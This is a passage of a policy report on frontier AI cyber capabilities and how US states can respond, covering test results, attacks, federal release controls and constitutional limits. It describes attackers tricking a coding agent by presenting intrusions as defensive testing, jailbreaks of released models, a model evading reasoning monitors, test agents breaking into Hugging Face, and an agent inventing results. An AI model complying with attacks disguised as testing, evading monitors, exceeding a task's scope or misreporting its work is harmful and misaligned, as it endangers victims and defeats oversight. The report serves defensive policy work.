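# How US states can respond to cyber risks from frontier AI

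## What advanced AI changes about cyberattacks on states

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, trained by a few companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models can now find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and, in tests, take over a simulated company network without human help. This ability matters greatly to US states because they pay benefits, run courts and prisons, hold tax and driving records, and regulate many of the utilities and hospitals that residents depend on. The company that trained a frontier model mostly decides who may use it, with some federal involvement, but a state is responsible for the consequences of an attack on its systems whichever model the attacker used.

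Criminals and foreign governments were attacking state agencies long before frontier AI existed. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, and unlikely that it will change what attackers want.

### How an attack proceeds

Many attacks start with a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. To use it, attackers need an exploit, a working method of abusing the flaw, which they can write themselves or get from someone else. The exploit gives them a foothold, often on a machine that faces the internet, such as the server behind a licensing portal. They can also get a foothold without a software flaw, through stolen passwords or phishing (deceptive messages that trick staff into giving up access).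 From there they look around the network, collect more passwords and move from machine to machine until they have an administrator's powers. The serious damage starts after that, when they copy records, encrypt them and demand a ransom, or shut a service down.

A patch is an update that removes a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers learn of before a patch exists. Until the vendor produces a patch, the owner can only restrict access to the system, watch it closely or take it offline.

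According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began through one of four familiar routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and flaws in remote-access services.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin for public bodies from California's state cyber threat centre, Cal-CSIC, set out which stages of a cyberattack AI speeds up. It covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners because of the model's cyber abilities. The bulletin put the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities first, since the model can search for them with limited human direction. Next came writing exploits, including ones that link several flaws together. Both used to take scarce experts a lot of time. The later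 stages can also be automated, because an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line) can explore a network, try a password, read the result and choose its next move.

### What tests of the models have found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, has run the most informative public tests of whether a model can join these stages together. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each puzzle tests a single skill, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network on which the attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was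 the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps over all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This simulation focuses on industrial control systems of the kind that power and water companies use. The earlier version got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, attributes some of the public dispute over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 to some commentators relying on the earlier version's results.

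The Last Ones left out much of what protects a real network. The model started with access to the network, which had no active defenders or defensive tools, and was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

By December 2026, AISI had tested models on a new simulation, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) records that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines to block malicious activity. The models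 were given only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the simulation and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

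These conditions still favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had disabled the safeguards that are meant to make public versions of the models refuse such requests. No security team, human or AI, was responding to alerts. One set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly with the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onward. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the researchers as saying that a setup error also let the models reach internal services more easily than intended, although the models still had no login credentials. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of how it would get in.

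Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British enterprise networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may well be more secure than many live ones. This matters for states because a small county office with old servers and nobody watching the alerts at night lacks the same defence that Zero Energy left out.

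Results on real products are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular had models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, against 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

It is easier to show that AI models' cyber abilities are growing than to measure how fast. AISI estimates the length of the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised that figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI warns that only six of its tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and that the newest models complete nearly all of them, so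 the suite can no longer measure those models well.

Weaker versions of these abilities are already in open-weight models, which no company can recall because anybody can download and run their trained parameters. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a July 2026 assessment of one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment was carried out by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers. Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. It was also tested on 41 recent flaws in a browser component, where the most severe outcome was running code of the model's own choosing. The best closed models achieved this on about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. According to Help Net Security, Haigh cited an AISI estimate that open-weight models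 trail the frontier by four to six months, and he expects them to have abilities like Astra's during 2027. If he is right, limits on access to the best models give a state months to prepare, and probably not years.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected in September and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and tricked the model into treating the work as defensive testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent then carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It searched for weaknesses, exploited them, stole passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data, while humans stepped in at a few decision points. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including governments, and broke into a small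 number of them. The model overstated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work.

Anthropic called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention, according to Jenkins (2026), who covered the states' reaction for Pluribus News. Anthropic itself estimated the AI's share of the work. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some of the developers' announcements about dangerous cyber abilities also serve as publicity, which is a reason to treat the percentage with caution, although publicity is less likely to explain the low success rate.

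On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert (text in JC Post, *FBI warning*, 2026) about ARTEX, an open-source program that connects a language model to hacking tools and automates an intrusion from reconnaissance to data theft. Criminals and nation-states were using it against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors (Greig, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, 2026). Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and attackers with minimal technical skill could run several at once. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. After a cloud backup service was compromised, attackers tried to sign in at more than 2,250 customer organisations. Some press accounts said these attempts succeeded, but the FBI's wording does not support that.

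ARTEX runs on outside AI models. Users can connect Claude or GPT, but the FBI found that they mostly chose cheap Chinese models from DeepSeek, which showed no observable guardrails when the user presented the work as security testing. *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports that the program is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and legacy services. Its traffic is noisy enough to set off alerts, but it moves so fast that defenders have little time to respond. The developer took the original program down in October, but copies still circulate. The FBI has since begun a 90-day campaign through all 55 of its field offices (Constantin 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*).

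A British case is closer to the work of a state government. Engadget reported that an AI-powered hack shut down some online services for days at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that rise may come from victims learning to recognise and report AI's involvement.

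Before the Zero Energy result, Woodward and Rogoyski observed that the known campaigns exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They argued that AI did not yet let attackers into systems with sound basic security. Zero Energy weakens that argument but does not refute it, because its models started from a favourable position and faced no security team. For most public agencies, the familiar weaknesses remain the more pressing danger.

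### Why the speed of patching decides who gains

When attackers develop exploits faster, agencies that patch slowly are exposed for longer. Suppose a vendor publishes a patch on day 0 and a state agency installs it 30 days later. If attackers have a working exploit on day 20, the agency is exposed for 10 days. If AI helps them develop one by day 1, the exposure almost triples to 29 days, even though the agency has changed nothing. Patching in 5 days would cut the exposure to 4 days.

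An agency's exposure is the number of days from the exploit's arrival to the patch's installation, or zero if the agency installs the patch first. An agency that patched in 15 days was safe from the slow attacker but is exposed for 14 days to the fast one, who has an exploit on day 1, so a schedule that was prudent a few years ago may no longer be. With a zero-day, attackers have the exploit before the vendor releases a patch. If they have it 10 days before, an agency that patches in 30 days is exposed for 40 days and one that patches in 5 days is exposed for 15. Neither agency can remove the 10 days before the vendor's fix. Attackers may never notice an exposed system, but programs such as ARTEX make it less safe to rely on that. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours.

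Public bodies are slow because they have limited resources and long patch cycles, according to Cal-CSIC. Agencies keep the cycles long because downtime in their systems, such as those that dispatch ambulances, can have serious consequences for the public.

Defenders can use the same models. Jenkins reported that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2026. Cal-CSIC says AI could help agencies check new code before putting it into service, search security records for intruders, and rank vulnerabilities so that response times fall from days towards hours. Defenders also have a head start when a vendor finds and fixes a flaw in its own product before anyone else knows about it.

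But a known flaw still needs a patch, and the patch protects only those who install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor repaired, which may help them attack agencies that have not yet installed the patch. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be models finding vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them. State and local bodies are likely to face this problem early, since many lack the staff to repair the flaws AI tools would uncover, according to Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level*. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that adding AI to poor security mostly produces a long list of problems to solve.

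### The roles in which a state can act

A state has the most direct power over the systems it owns. It can patch them faster, take neglected servers off the internet and require a second proof of identity at login, which makes stolen passwords less useful, a problem patching can't fix. But much of what an attacker could damage belongs to others. Power, water, hospitals and communications are critical infrastructure, meaning services whose failure would endanger the public, and the state can regulate them through bodies such as utility commissions, which can make security a condition of doing business. The state also buys a lot of software and, increasingly, AI, and its contracts can require vendors to fix flaws by a deadline or report breaches.

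As a prosecutor, a state can charge attackers it can reach and, through its attorney general, sue companies that broke state law. Foreign intelligence officers are mostly beyond its reach. The legislature funds the state's other roles and sets their powers, and in California and New York it has also placed duties on the developers of frontier models. When prevention fails, the state has to act as an emergency manager, keeping essential services going, sharing warnings and restoring damaged systems. California houses Cal-CSIC in its emergency services office for this kind of work. The immediate steps in the centre's Mythos bulletin include confirming whom agencies would call in an incident.

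## Who decides when a frontier model is released

The company that trained a frontier model decides when to release it, who may use it and which abilities to hold back. No federal statute requires the company to get approval first, and according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, no comprehensive federal framework for AI exists. Federal officials can persuade a company to limit a release. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls so broad that Anthropic switched off two models worldwide.

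| Step | Who decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | The company | No federal duty |
| Capability thresholds | The company, in its own safety policy | No federal duty; some states require large developers to publish a policy |
| Testing by outsiders | The company, by agreement with the testers | Voluntary |
| General or restricted release | The company, sometimes after a federal request | Voluntary |
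| Withdrawal | The company, or in effect the Commerce Department | Binding if the department imposes a licence requirement |

### Internal tests and capability thresholds

Developers test a model's cyber abilities while they are still building it, and compare the results with thresholds in a safety policy. The policy names levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards the company will apply at each. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework and first published it in December 2023. Its top level for cyber is "Critical", above "High". As OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

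- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI wrote these conditions and also judges whether a model meets them. Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave it considerable discretion.

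GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations, the company announced that it could no longer rule out Critical abilities. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and presented some of the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws that AISI and CAISI also used to test Kimi K3. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 more recent ones. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. In tests led by human experts, it built an attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the computer when the browser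 opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI ran these tests itself. In separate tests by Irregular, Astra did much better than its predecessor but solved none of the hardest challenges, so a Critical rating does not mean that a model can break into every system.

OpenAI also slowed the training of its models. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August, though no regulator had ordered any of these steps.

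### Testing by outsiders

The US government, the UK's AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Claude Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released it in June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). They looked for jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities at once. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

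CAISI does much of the federal testing, under voluntary agreements with developers. By June 2026, Anthropic had been testing models with federal partners before release for nearly two years, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). CAISI has no power to license models, so a worrying result does not by itself stop a release. But the agreements let the government examine a model, and increasingly its safeguards, while the company can still change them.

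On 30 June, Anthropic expanded its commitments under this arrangement. It promised designated federal partners more early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, its own technical staff and a large allocation of computing power. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra. Neither company mentioned state governments in these commitments.

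### General or restricted release

Anthropic took the most cautious course with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious flaws in nearly every operating system during testing. In April 2026 the company gave access only to a group of technology and cybersecurity companies, through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers obtained a similar tool. Anthropic briefed CISA, the federal civilian cyber defence agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but it chose the partners itself. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* reported that firms specialising in critical infrastructure security did not seem to have a strong presence in the group. Even the Treasury Department was reportedly still seeking access.

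Two months later Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the public on 9 June with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them should reach only harmless abilities. As a result, the model also refuses some legitimate work.

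OpenAI made a similar division when it released Astra on 3 September. Most users got a version that refuses much advanced cyber work. A small group of testers got the full abilities first, with wider access for defenders to follow through its Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company's monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Astra sometimes evaded them when researchers instructed it to.

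Google also reserves a more permissive cyber model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, for vetted defenders. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* concludes that developers deliberately sell ordinary customers less capability than they know their models have. This also applies to state agencies with ordinary subscriptions.

Companies do not always decide alone when to release a frontier model. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. OpenAI described this as a short-term step. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was not quite the process the company thought optimal. OpenAI presented its decision as a response to a request, and these accounts do not suggest that officials issued a legal order.

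### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company privately that certain exports need a licence. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide the Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

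The Commerce Department's letter imposed a legal restriction that took effect immediately, but it did not forbid Americans to use the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it decided to disable both models worldwide, which was the only way it saw to comply.

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

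Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted that these powers extended that far. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its trained parameters or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also said that using software over the cloud is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would hardly be needed if the department already had that power. The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

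The evidence behind the letter is also in dispute. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But this account comes from the company that lost its product, and the government did not publish its own evidence. Mayer Brown accepted that the concern about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis in the models' reported offensive abilities.

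On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, ending the licence requirement after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier. It said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

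The controls ended with conditions. Sobhan, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. By restricting models already on the market, the department had obtained promises about future models that no statute required.

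### What the federal government has set up

Ten days before the suspension, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on new models. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Section 3 of the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

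The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the model goes to those partners, which may be well before its public release. The review is voluntary, although some press accounts called it a requirement. Section 3(c) of the order adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models.

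That denial applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give federal departments. The Commerce Department could therefore require Anthropic to obtain export licences ten days later without contradicting the order's text, although the effect on Fable 5 was much like withdrawing a permit.

Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, though the rest of the system is mostly voluntary. But the order gives no one the power to make a company hand over an unreleased model. It does not mention CAISI, and it requires only that the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, be consulted through NIST.

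The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order keeps the threshold for covered models classified but does not require the framework to be secret. The White House still had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

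The same order created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. It is meant to handle the large number of flaws discovered as a result of model releases, but it has no authority over the releases themselves. The White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive reports, rank them and coordinate checks. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that volunteer. SecurityWeek noted that the White House did not name the companies or the AI models involved, or explain how Gold Eagle ranks flaws.

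By September, Gold Eagle was reporting flaws to software makers through VINCE, a platform that CISA already used for disclosure. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, stressed that organisations under attack should still report incidents through the ordinary channels. It also warned participating companies that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the federal law that protects them when they share information about flaws, was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

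On 29 September the White House added a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and CBS News describe the four layers of oversight the companies agreed to. Internal controls will monitor models in training and in use, partly to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that the controls work, an outside auditor will review them, and a board committee will oversee both. The accord is voluntary and nonbinding, and none of these layers gives anyone outside the company power to stop a release.

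Federal officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. These deadlines have not passed, so there is little evidence of what the accord has changed.

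### Where states come in

A state's best source of advance information is what companies publish, whether by choice or because they have to. OpenAI's announcement on 7 August came 27 days before it released Astra, which gave agencies enough time to patch exposed servers and check their emergency contacts. Several states also require large developers to publish their safety policies, so officials can read the thresholds in those policies before a model reaches them.

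States learn much less from the federal process. Section 3 of the June order provides for sharing classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not list states among the recipients. Is-informed letters are also private. When everyone lost access to Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, any state agency that relied on it would have had no more notice than Anthropic's other customers.

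States have somewhat more room to influence who gets restricted models. Section 2(c) of the order directed CISA to help state and local authorities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A governor can therefore ask CISA or a developer to include state security teams, rural hospitals or local utilities, and some states have negotiated their own access. However, the order leaves the choice of early partners to developers and the federal government, without giving states a vote.

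Gold Eagle also has no stated role for state governments. The order names the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure as partners, and the White House said Gold Eagle's findings would go to defenders in the federal government and the private sector. A publicly owned water or power utility might qualify as an operator. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal AI policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's list of the groups it is expected to consult includes companies, infrastructure providers and religious organisations, but not state governments.

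### Should companies and federal agencies keep these decisions?

Much of the case for the present arrangement is that developers and federal agencies know things that states don't. A developer sees a model's abilities before anyone else and can act quickly. OpenAI, for example, announced its concern about Astra the day after forming it. Federal agencies have intelligence about foreign attackers that states lack. A model released online is also available in every state at once, so fifty separate release decisions would be hard to reconcile. Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, told Capitol News Illinois that he would prefer strong federal regulation to a patchwork of state laws. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued in the same report that conflicting laws would hurt startups.

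Others worry that more control would slow defenders down. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated in June that China was three to six months behind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026). He said adversaries would have comparable technology within months whatever the United States did, and feared that a later administration could turn the voluntary process into an approval system.

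The companies' record gives this side some support. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI delayed Astra, although no law required it. But outsiders could do little to check whether either company had made the right decision, and both had commercial reasons to release. Didech objects that developers write their own safety plans and then decide whether those plans are sufficient. Illinois has responded by requiring annual outside audits. Stokes worries that such audits are untried and might give the public false confidence.

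Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at Comcast, argued at the Broadband Breakfast event that companies should not decide alone who gets access, because a private list can leave out organisations that critical infrastructure depends on. He wanted a public and transparent process, which the federal government has not yet provided. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) criticised private, one-off directives for leaving industry and the public uninformed about the threat. It also reported speculation that the administration had singled out Anthropic, since the Department of War had already designated the company a supply chain risk in February. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

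This secrecy makes it harder for a state agency to decide which systems to repair first, because it may not know when a more capable model is coming or how federal experts rate it. Amy Robertson, a cyber intelligence engineer at the defence contractor MITRE, told the same event that 30 days' notice might be enough to identify some of the worst problems but not to prepare defenders to respond to them.

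Release decisions do not cover every risk. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the rules now under discussion focus on the terms of public release, while the Hugging Face break-in happened during a company's internal test, after the company had reduced the models' safeguards. American release decisions also do not bind foreign developers. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They published their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for making the model's parameters public, but neither body could prevent Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing it.

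## What the Constitution and federal policy allow states to do

A state can pass a law to protect its residents without specific permission from the US Constitution. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and the Tenth Amendment leaves the rest to the states or the people. Lawyers call the states' general authority over health, safety and welfare the police power. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court relied on this power to uphold a fine for refusing a smallpox vaccination. Fire codes and restaurant inspections rest on the same power, and so would a state rule on the security of water systems or AI models.

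The legal question is whether federal law or the Constitution blocks a state cyber measure. A federal statute may override the measure, or the measure may violate the Constitution by burdening trade between states too heavily, forcing companies to speak, or intruding on foreign affairs.

### Displacement by federal law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, comes from the Supremacy Clause, which puts the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Preemption is express when a federal statute explicitly bars states from regulating a subject. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) gives the example of airline deregulation, in which Congress also barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.

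Preemption can also be implied, as *Arizona v. United States* (2012) shows. Arizona had made it a state crime for immigrants to fail to carry federal registration papers. The Court struck that down because Congress had regulated the registration of foreigners so fully that it left states no room. Arizona had also made it a crime for unauthorised immigrants to seek work. The Court also struck that down because it obstructed Congress's decision to penalise employers instead of workers.

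Federal law does not always override a state rule that is merely stricter than the federal one. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a Vermont jury's verdict against a drug company for a weak warning, even though federal regulators had approved the label. The Court reasoned that the company could have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law.

State laws on frontier models have little federal law to conflict with so far, since federal testing is voluntary. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the preferences of federal officials do not displace state law without a basis in a statute or the Constitution. A new act of Congress could quickly change what states are allowed to do.

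### Burdens on trade between states

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer from this that states may not obstruct interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down state laws that favour local businesses over outside competitors. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats both alike fails only if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

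Companies often make a third argument, that a state may not control what they do in other states. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened this argument considerably. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects outside the state, and the Court upheld the dismissal of the farmers' case by five votes to four.

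Three justices thought judges could not sensibly weigh a farmer's costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. But six wanted to keep the *Pike* balancing test, and four of those six would have let the farmers' case continue. A company with strong evidence of a nationwide burden can therefore still bring a *Pike* claim.

An AI developer that must change its model before selling it to Californians is in much the same position as the out-of-state pork producers in *Ross*. But *Ross* treated older cases about trucks and trains separately, because conflicting state rules in those cases could obstruct interstate transport itself. A developer could argue that an online model serving all fifty states at once is closer to interstate transport than to the sale of pork. That argument is weaker if the developer can block access to the model in one state, as many websites do by checking a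 user's location. Location is easier to check than nationality, which Anthropic was unable to check in June.

### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment protects companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. Courts are most lenient when a state requires a business to disclose facts about what it sells. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), such a rule stands if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial", the requirement reasonably relates to a state interest, and compliance isn't unduly burdensome. Courts require a much stronger justification for rules outside that category. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), for example, the Supreme Court blocked a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices, some about state-funded abortions.

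The precedent that poses the greatest difficulty for AI transparency laws is probably *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), from the federal appeals court that covers California. The state had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court found that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take a public position on contested subjects. A report that an intruder stole a model's parameters on a certain date is much closer to plain fact, while a forecast of whether a model might cause a catastrophe is somewhere between plain fact and a position on a contested subject.

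Laws that dictate what a model may produce raise a First Amendment problem. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. It did not decide whether an AI model's output is speech, or whose speech it would be.

### Foreign affairs and defence

States may not make treaties or wage war, and courts have sometimes struck down state laws that interfered with diplomacy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The Court found that the law interfered with the President's policy of settling claims on those policies by negotiation, which was set out in agreements with foreign governments.

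Foreign spies' use of AI does not by itself invalidate a state rule on AI. Every state prosecutes hackers, some of whom work for foreign governments. A state rule is more likely to be struck down if it singles out a country or contradicts a particular federal decision. For example, a ban on private use of all Chinese models would be harder to defend in court than a rule that applied the same security standard to models from anywhere.

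### Federal commands and state purchasing

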